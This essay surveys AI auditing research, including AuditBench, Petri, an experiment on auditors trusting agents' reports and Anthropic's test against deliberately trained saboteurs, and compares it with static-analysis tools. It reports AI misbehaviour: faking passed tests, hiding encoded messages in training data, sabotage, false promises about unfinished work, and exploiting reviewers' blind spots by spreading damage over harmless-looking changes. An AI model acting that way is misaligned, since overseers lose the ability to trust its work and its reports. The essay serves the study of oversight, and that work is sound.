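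Some local flaws appear only under special conditions. One target embedded encoded messages about AI welfare in synthetic training data. A single message would prove the flaw, but the target wrote them only when it treated its task as generating such data, and ordinary prompts often failed to trigger the behaviour.

A tool can help an agent find the comparison it needs, as happened with the model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat. One tool made the target write user messages itself, and the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried users from different AI companies and saw the favouritism. With this tool and a helper model, the agent succeeded in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. A report could reasonably document this flaw by quoting two replies side by side, although neither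 reply is wrong on its own.

The high detection rate for the absence flaw is weak evidence that auditors notice omissions. A target with a strong concern for animals will probably show it in its responses, so an auditor can recognise the concern without noticing that the target withheld information. AuditBench has no model that simply skips a required step, the way the grocer's assistant skips the allergy question.

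### Accurate evidence and wrong hypotheses

Tools that revealed useful evidence often did little to improve the investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents didn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool, the agent never called it. When agents could force the first words of the target's reply, they often chose words that it would probably have used anyway.

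Poor evidence also distracted the agents. When researchers pushed models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued these. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat. In half of their runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with only chat almost never raised. This helps explain why the summaries made agents better at detecting agreement with mistakes but worse at detecting concern for animals.

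Finally, agents misinterpreted good evidence. One tool showed that a model's internal activity was related to the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a strong clue that the model faked passing tests. But the agents asked it general questions about puzzles and coding instead of giving the model a problem it couldn't solve.

The model that became more peppy is the clearest example of a flaw spread over a conversation. Petri's summaries described its escalating enthusiasm, but the agents that read them reported sycophancy instead. Petri's judge had therefore noticed the change over several turns and had room to report it in its summary. The error came when the agents interpreted that summary. Petri's list of dimensions may have contributed, since it includes sycophancy and positive emotion but not a change of tone over time.

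### An auditor that relies on other agents' conclusions

The agents that followed Petri's summaries relied on another system's account of the evidence. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured how much damage such an account can do when it is wrong.

In the experiment, six AI agents each handled one step of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. A program planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a figure that contradicted earlier records or a missing document. Each agent filed a report, which could include the step where it thought the problem began. An auditor, running on a different model, then had to name the step where the defect was planted.

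The table shows how often the auditor was right when the six agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini.

| What the auditor read | No agent had named the true step | An agent had named the true step |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' reports | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| The same reports without the "suspected origin" line | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| The original documents | 60.3% | 76.7% |

A random guess among the five steps would be right 20% of the time, so with the full reports the auditor did much worse than chance when the agents were wrong. Deleting one line raised its accuracy in those cases by 41 points, but lowered it by about 15 points when the agents were right. Deleting the line therefore raises overall accuracy if the agents miss the true step in more than about 26% of cases, and they missed it in 59.5%.

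Newer auditors had the same weakness. When no agent had named the true step, deleting the line raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

Missing documents were harder to trace than contradictory figures. When the agents were wrong, the main auditor traced 16.3% of the contradictions and 0.7% of the omissions. Without the line, it traced 63.6% and 40.2%. The line therefore lowered the rate by slightly more points for contradictions, but it eliminated nearly all correct findings on omissions. Some of the difference may come from the test cases, because in half of the omissions a human reviewer found it debatable whether the missing document mattered.

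Arslan also tested whether the auditor raised allegations of its own, using a prompt that allowed it to report no defect. The auditor alleged nothing in 7,996 cases where every agent was silent. None of those cases had a defect, so its silence was correct and doesn't show that it only repeats what others have written. Arslan's results group all the defective cases together, so they don't show how often the auditor found a defect that every agent had missed.

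False alarms are better evidence that the auditor repeats agents' conclusions. When an agent raised a false alarm in a case without defects, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases and 62.6% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 cases. If reports separated observations from conclusions, a designer could withhold the conclusions from the auditor.

### Searching across many conversations

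Some methods look for patterns in large collections of conversations. At OpenAI, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to search real ChatGPT conversations in three steps:

1. A judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. It works out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and supports its diagnosis with quotations.
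3. Models group the diagnoses from many conversations and summarise the common themes.

Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. The judges could find faults without a list of what to look for. Their findings also matched what was already known about differences between models, including complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o.

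The judges reported flaws that were spread across several turns, despite the requirement to quote. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive turns by asking permission to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. No single question was a problem, but together they became annoying, and the user asked it to stop. In another, it promised to finish work in the background, gave delivery times, and admitted hours later that it couldn't do the work. The judge inferred from the contradiction that the earlier promises had been false.

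The user's reaction also provides evidence that isn't in the model's output. One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, ran it and lost all their data. A judge would have had little reason to object to the code alone, because it deleted whole rows, which was one reasonable reading of the request. The user's complaint showed that ChatGPT should have asked for clarification first.

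This also limits the method, because users don't react to faults they can't see. Customers of the biased grocery assistant would have no reason to become upset. Grouping the diagnoses wouldn't help either, because the preference would show up only in a count across chats, and no single chat would produce a diagnosis to group.

Sheshadri and colleagues used counts to find an accidental flaw in their own models. They had a model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours that nobody had implanted. Some targets continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. A classifier built for this fault found it in 2,240 transcripts, 2,235 of which came from models with the same type of training against confession.

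That concentration led the researchers to a bug in the training data, where about 11% of the examples ended with a user's message instead of the assistant's. If they had seen only one invented message, they could have mistaken it for a glitch. They retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The other suspected behaviours appeared in under 1% of about 17,000 repeated samples, so the researchers treated them as possible chance events.

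### What a clean audit supports

Combining thousands of transcripts can also hide flaws that are obvious in a single one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two harmless versions. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, along with a summary report and average scores.

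The automated report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had correctly flagged sabotage in almost all the relevant transcripts from the other two, including some where the model explicitly stated its intent. But the summary left out those findings, and the two models' average scores were no higher than those of the harmless models, which also misbehaved in various ways. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.07 points.

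A human auditor who didn't know which models were saboteurs identified all five models correctly within two hours, mainly by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The pipeline lost quotable evidence that it would have preserved by reporting the worst transcripts alongside the averages.

Anthropic has cited its audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company. How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the audit would have caught a flaw that was present. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular flaw, and the audit never raises a false alarm.

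| Chance that the audit catches the flaw | Chance that the flaw is present after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 70%, as for the red-teaming agent | 3.2% |
| 35.5%, as for AuditBench's agent with ordinary chat | 6.7% |
| 22.2%, as for AuditBench's hardest models | 8.0% |
| 0%, for a flaw that the audit can't detect | 10% |

These borrowed detection rates are only a rough guide because they come from artificial flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make an implanted behaviour easier to find than one that develops naturally. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' test weren't trained to hide, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Their result suggests that an audit can catch overt sabotage when a person reads the worst transcripts, but it gives little reason to expect the same audit to notice a missing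 safety step or a slight bias across thousands of acceptable answers.

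## Static analysis of software and the price of avoiding false alarms

Static analysis means searching a program for bugs without running it. Software companies have done this with automated tools for decades, and they found that programmers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Programmers also often dismissed reports they couldn't follow, so some toolmakers moved towards simple, local bugs even without a rule about evidence. But static analysis has found many missing safety checks by comparing each piece of code with similar code elsewhere.

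### Why a tool has to give something up

Many programming rules are easy to check from the text of a program. For example, code that takes a lock to stop other parts of the program from changing shared data must later release that lock. A tool can follow each path through the code after the lock is taken and report any path that ends without releasing it. The tool can also check paths that ordinary testing rarely reaches, such as those that handle unusual errors.

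No tool can find every bug, raise no false alarms and work automatically on all programs. Suppose a program performs a long calculation and then divides by zero. The division happens only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect bug-finder would have to tell whether any given calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

A static analysis tool can easily avoid missed bugs or false alarms if it doesn't have to avoid both. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's pointed out that a tool can miss nothing by flagging every line, or raise no false alarms by flagging none. Useful tools have to compromise. Some require programmers to add notes about what the code should do, which makes the analysis less automatic. Others miss some bugs by design.

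The developers of Coverity, a commercial tool launched in 2002, accepted that it would miss some bugs. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues (2010) write that they were willing to skip a function or even a whole file if analysing it produced too many false alarms.

### How many false alarms programmers tolerated

Three companies have published accounts of how many false reports their users would tolerate, as a share of all reports. These limits are rules of thumb from experience, not results of experiments. A limit of 10% means a precision of at least 90%.

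| Tool | Share of reports that could be false |
|---|---|
| Coverity | Above 30% easily caused problems; the target was below 20% |
| Google, checks that stop a program from being built | None |
| Google, comments during code review | Up to 10% |
| Facebook | No fixed limit, with more tolerance for security bugs |

At Coverity, the first few reports mattered most, because people tended to dismiss the tool if about three in a row were false. When Bessey and colleagues had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, they usually chose fewer false alarms.

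Google counts a report as an "effective false positive" if the programmer takes no action, even when the bug is real. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues explain in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) that Google does this because programmers, not toolmakers, decide whether a tool is worth using. In 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%.

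Programmers ignored reports because of bad timing as well as false alarms. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company first ran its tool Infer overnight and sent programmers a list of 20 to 30 bugs. By the company's estimate, fewer than 20% were false, yet programmers fixed almost none. When Infer instead commented on new code during review, they fixed over 70%. The analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same, but the programmers were already thinking about the code.

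Users complain much less about missed bugs than about false alarms because they rarely know that a bug was missed. A fault in Coverity's early research version made it ignore most uses of arrays, a basic way of storing data, for more than nine months. A company that relies on complaints to improve its tool will therefore tend to fix false alarms first.

### True reports that were hard to explain

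Programmers often labelled correct reports as false alarms because they didn't understand them. One Google check warned that a text-formatting function was receiving too many values. The function accepted only the placeholder "%s", but programmers assumed it accepted others. About once a week, someone complained that a correct warning was wrong. The complaints stopped after Google added the rule about "%s" to the warning message.

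For many years, Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, where two parts of a program interfere with each other by running at the same time. Many of these are distributed flaws, because each part works correctly alone. Bessey and colleagues could find such errors without much difficulty, but even with better wording, they couldn't explain them to many users.

They did keep using complicated analysis to remove false alarms. Users never saw the reports that the tool suppressed, so nobody had to understand why it suppressed them. An AI overseer could develop the same imbalance if it had to justify every finding it reported but not the ones it withheld.

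The order of reports can also favour local bugs. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) ranked their research tool's reports partly by how easy they were to diagnose, putting local errors above global ones and errors that spanned a few lines above those that spanned many. They then read from the top and stopped when too many reports were false, so they could miss a global error that the tool had detected.

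Facebook made a different choice. Distefano and colleagues wanted to catch bugs that involve several procedures (separate blocks of code that call one another), which in some categories accounted for more than half of the bugs that programmers fixed. In the encryption library OpenSSL, Facebook's tool Infer found a bug whose explanation had 61 steps, but the report still pointed to a single line, where the program used a value that might not exist. The maintainers fixed this bug and the 14 others that Facebook reported with it.

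Facebook also reported concurrency errors. Programmers fixed about half of them, less than the usual 70%, but said they valued the reports because such errors are hard to track down by hand.

Facebook's tool for finding security bugs, Zoncolan, commented directly on new code only when a category of report was very reliable. It sent less certain reports to a security engineer on duty, and the rest went into a full list for specialists. Before showing a category to ordinary programmers, the team often filtered out reports with long explanations but kept them in the full list. Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook identified, and the company knew of about 11 that the tool should have caught but missed.

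### What happens when flaws are rare

Even an accurate overseer can produce mostly false reports if real flaws are rare. If a share *b* of cases are flawed, and the overseer has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of sound cases, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times r}{b \times r + (1-b) \times f}$$

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) apply this to tools that look for invented or garbled citations in research papers. They tested the tools on a set in which more than half of the citations were faulty, then calculated how precise the tools would be if only 2% were. The table shows the projected results for 10,000 citations, of which 200 are faulty.

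| Verifier | Faulty citations flagged | Sound citations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 183 | 1,578 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 193 | 4,684 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 182 | 6,880 | 3% |

Gemini has the highest precision of the independent tools, but it misses more than half of the faulty citations. Claude catches nearly twice as many faulty citations as Gemini but flags three times as many sound ones. If Gemini caught every faulty citation and still flagged 5% of sound ones, its precision would rise only to 29%. It would have to flag no more than about 1% of sound citations to reach 50% precision at its current recall.

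The 2% figure may be too high. Kim and colleagues cite an audit that found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by a major AI conference, or 1.1%. A paper usually cites dozens of works, so the share of citations that were invented was probably much lower, unless the audit missed most of them. If one citation in 1,000 is faulty, Gemini's precision falls below 1%.

Kim and colleagues' own tool has a higher precision, about 25% at the 2% rate. When an AI model also checks the cases that the tool can't settle, precision rises to about 35%. However, the researchers developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit.

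Database searches raised recall but caused many false alarms, because models often flagged a citation when just one database had no record of it. Real papers are often missing from at least one database. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a citation as missing only if several databases lack it, and sending the other cases to a person.

Designers are also more tempted to drop structural findings when flaws are rare. Comparing distant passages creates more chances for a false alarm than reading one passage at a time, so a designer who looked only at precision might turn structural findings off even without a quotation rule.

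### Finding a missing check from what other code does

Static analysis can report an omission only when it has a rule to apply. If the rule is that code must check a function's result before using it, the tool can point to the line that uses the result unchecked. Large programs have thousands of such rules, and often nobody has written them down. Engler and colleagues found a way to infer them from the code.

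Their simplest method looks for contradictions. In one part of Linux, the code tested whether a piece of data was missing and, if it was, tried to print an error message using that data. The test makes sense only if the data might be missing, but the message works only if it is present, so one of the two must be wrong. Quoting both lines is enough to prove it. This check found 79 bugs in Linux and raised 26 false alarms.

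For missing checks, they used statistics:

1. The tool assumes that every function can fail, so code should always check its result.
2. For each function, it counts how many calls check the result and how many don't.
3. It ranks the unchecked calls, putting first those where nearly all the other calls to the same function have a check.
4. A person reads down the list and stops when too many reports are false.

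The ranking uses a *z*-statistic, which measures how far the observed share of checked calls is above or below an expected share. If *e* of *n* calls have a check and the expected share is $p_0$, then

$$z = \frac{e/n - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Engler and colleagues usually set the expected share, $p_0$, at 0.9. If 97 of 100 calls have a check, the observed share is 0.07 higher and the standard error is 0.03, so *z* is about 2.3.

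| Calls with a check | Share | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80% | −3.3 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| 97 of 100 | 97% | 2.3 |
| 970 of 1,000 | 97% | 7.4 |

If 97 of 100 calls include a check, the three that don't are good candidates for bugs. If only 9 of 10 calls include it, the one exception could still be a serious bug, but it ranks lower because there is much less evidence that the check is required.

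A high *z* doesn't prove that a bug exists. If programmers checked a function's result 90% of the time on average, the chance that at least 97 of 100 calls would have a check is a little under 1%. In a system with thousands of functions, some would reach that level by chance. This is one reason to use *z* to decide which reports to read first and have a person confirm each one.

In the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD, this method found 195 missing checks with 37 false alarms, a precision of 84%. In 116 of the 195 cases, the researchers hadn't known that the function could fail. They had reported bugs from earlier versions of both systems, so programmers had already fixed many of the easy ones. Nobody knows how many missing checks remained, so the study doesn't give recall.

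This is strong evidence that a tool can report omissions precisely and still show where they are. The report identifies the line that lacks a check and gives a count of the other calls as evidence. A person can confirm the finding by reading that line and a few of the other calls.

### Where comparison stops working

The method needs many similar cases, and most of them have to be right. If the grocer's assistant asks about allergies in 97 of 100 chats, a tool could infer the rule and flag the other three even without a written policy. If the assistant never asks, the tool has no pattern to learn from, and only a written policy or outside knowledge would reveal the omission. Copied mistakes cause a similar problem. Engler and colleagues found the same missing lock release in five Linux device drivers because programmers had copied the faulty code from one to another.

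Design flaws often have no similar cases to compare them with. Suppose an online shop's designers never limited how many refunds a customer can get for one order. If the shop has only one refund function, a tool can't compare it with others. Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues (2006), in *From Uncertainty to Belief*, combined more sources of evidence to infer rules from code, but the code still has to contain some sign of the rule.

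An AI reviewer may be able to suggest a refund limit even though nothing in this program implies one, because it has seen many other shops' software in training. But its evidence would then be general knowledge, which a person can't check by looking at the code.

### AI code reviewers

Developers of AI code reviewers have made much the same choice as Coverity. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that more than 5,000 engineers at Meta have used. One model lists possible problems in a code change, giving the file, line number and reason for each. A second model scores the problems from 0 to 10, and a program removes those that score low or fail a set of fixed rules.

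| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's first model alone | 13.48% | 9.25% |
| Meta's full system | 78.20% | 1.20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 30.43% | 30.58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles, with the fixed rules | 51.63% | 11.45% |

In Meta's system, a second model and a set of rules removed about 87% of the first model's correct findings, while Heimdallr's verifier removed at most 27% of the correct findings in smart contracts. The published figures imply that Meta's full system made only about three comments on a test set of roughly 80 code changes, so its precision of 78% is a rough estimate.

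The recall figures are also uncertain. Wong and colleagues built the answer key from problems that three other AI models had found and engineers had confirmed. A correct comment about any other problem would count as a mistake. The researchers don't report results for local and structural problems separately, so we can't tell from the study which kind the system lost more often.

They defend the choice by saying that developers want valid comments and don't mind if the system misses some problems. That is reasonable for the problems it looks for, such as repeated code or poor readability, since human reviewers still read the changes. The system can still report flaws that span several places in the code, even though each comment needs a line number. In one published example, it reported that two files contained the same logic and attached the comment to a line in one of them.

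OpenAI's code reviewer is also designed to favour precision, but it has access to the whole codebase and can run code. In a talk about the work, Trębacz reported that reviewing with this access performed much better than reading only the proposed change. Wider access should help with distributed flaws in particular, because a change can look correct until the reviewer reads the code that depends on it. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

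### Bugs that a crash can confirm

When Anthropic used Claude to find security flaws in early 2026, the need for evidence affected which ones it looked for. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, and a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher confirmed each one, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

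Anthropic focused on memory corruption, where a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. These bugs are fairly easy to confirm because they often crash the program, and standard tools can detect many that don't. A logic error is harder to confirm because the program keeps running. For example, a website might show one customer another customer's orders without any sign of a fault.

Anthropic wanted to avoid sending invented bugs to volunteer maintainers, who already receive many of them. The choice was sensible, and the results were valuable. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later project, Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. But we can't tell from the count of 500 how good Claude is at finding logic errors, or how common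 they are in the same software.

Here, an evidence requirement clearly influenced the search before it started. Anthropic's choice favoured flaws that could be tested for automatically, wherever they were in the code, so it doesn't show a preference for local flaws. A crash can prove that a check is missing, as the test that orders minus three cartons of milk does, but it can also expose a distributed flaw, such as one function discarding data that another later tries to use.

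### How far the comparison with AI oversight holds

People who monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour face the same problem with false alarms as makers of static analysis tools, because serious misconduct is rare and reviewers have limited time. Reviewers may also dismiss a true report that they can't follow. Engler and colleagues' method could probably help find steps that agents skipped, because agents that perform the same task thousands of times produce many similar records to compare.

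Missed flaws can do far more harm in AI oversight than in ordinary software. At 16% precision, a reviewer reads about six reports for each real flaw, which takes about an hour if each report takes ten minutes to check. Few programmers would spend an hour on a minor bug, but an AI company should gladly do so to catch a model sabotaging its security. The limits of 10 to 30% false reports that programmers tolerated are therefore a poor guide for serious risks. Facebook's arrangement for security bugs seems a better model, since its specialists could also see the less certain reports.

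AI systems might also exploit an overseer's blind spots. Ordinary bugs don't depend on what a tool can detect, but a model trying to sabotage a project could spread the damage over several changes that each look harmless. A model might also learn to exploit these blind spots without intending sabotage, if training rewarded it for work that passed review. Trębacz and colleagues include deliberate flaws among the risks of AI-written code and present code review as one of several safeguards, alongside monitoring a model's reasoning and actions. At OpenAI, the same model both writes and reviews code, so it may miss the same kinds of flaw in both roles.
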